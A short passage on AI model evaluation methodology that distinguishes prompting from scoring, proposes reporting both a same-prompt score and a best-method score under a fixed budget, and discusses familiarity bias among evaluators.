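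NAAIMES distinguishes between how evaluators get answers from a model and how they score them. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should be the same when evaluators want to compare how models respond to a particular prompt, but can differ when they want to find out what each model can do. An evaluator can do both by reporting two scores, one from the same simple prompt for every model and one from the best method found for each model within a fixed budget of staff time and computing.

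Even equal budgets favour some models, because a team that has spent years working with one company's models will get more out of a week with that company's newest model than a week with an unfamiliar one. Evaluators could reduce this advantage by inviting each developer to suggest prompts and then testing them on problems the developer has never seen. If an open model has no developer willing to take part, someone else would have to do that work, and small evaluators often can't afford it.
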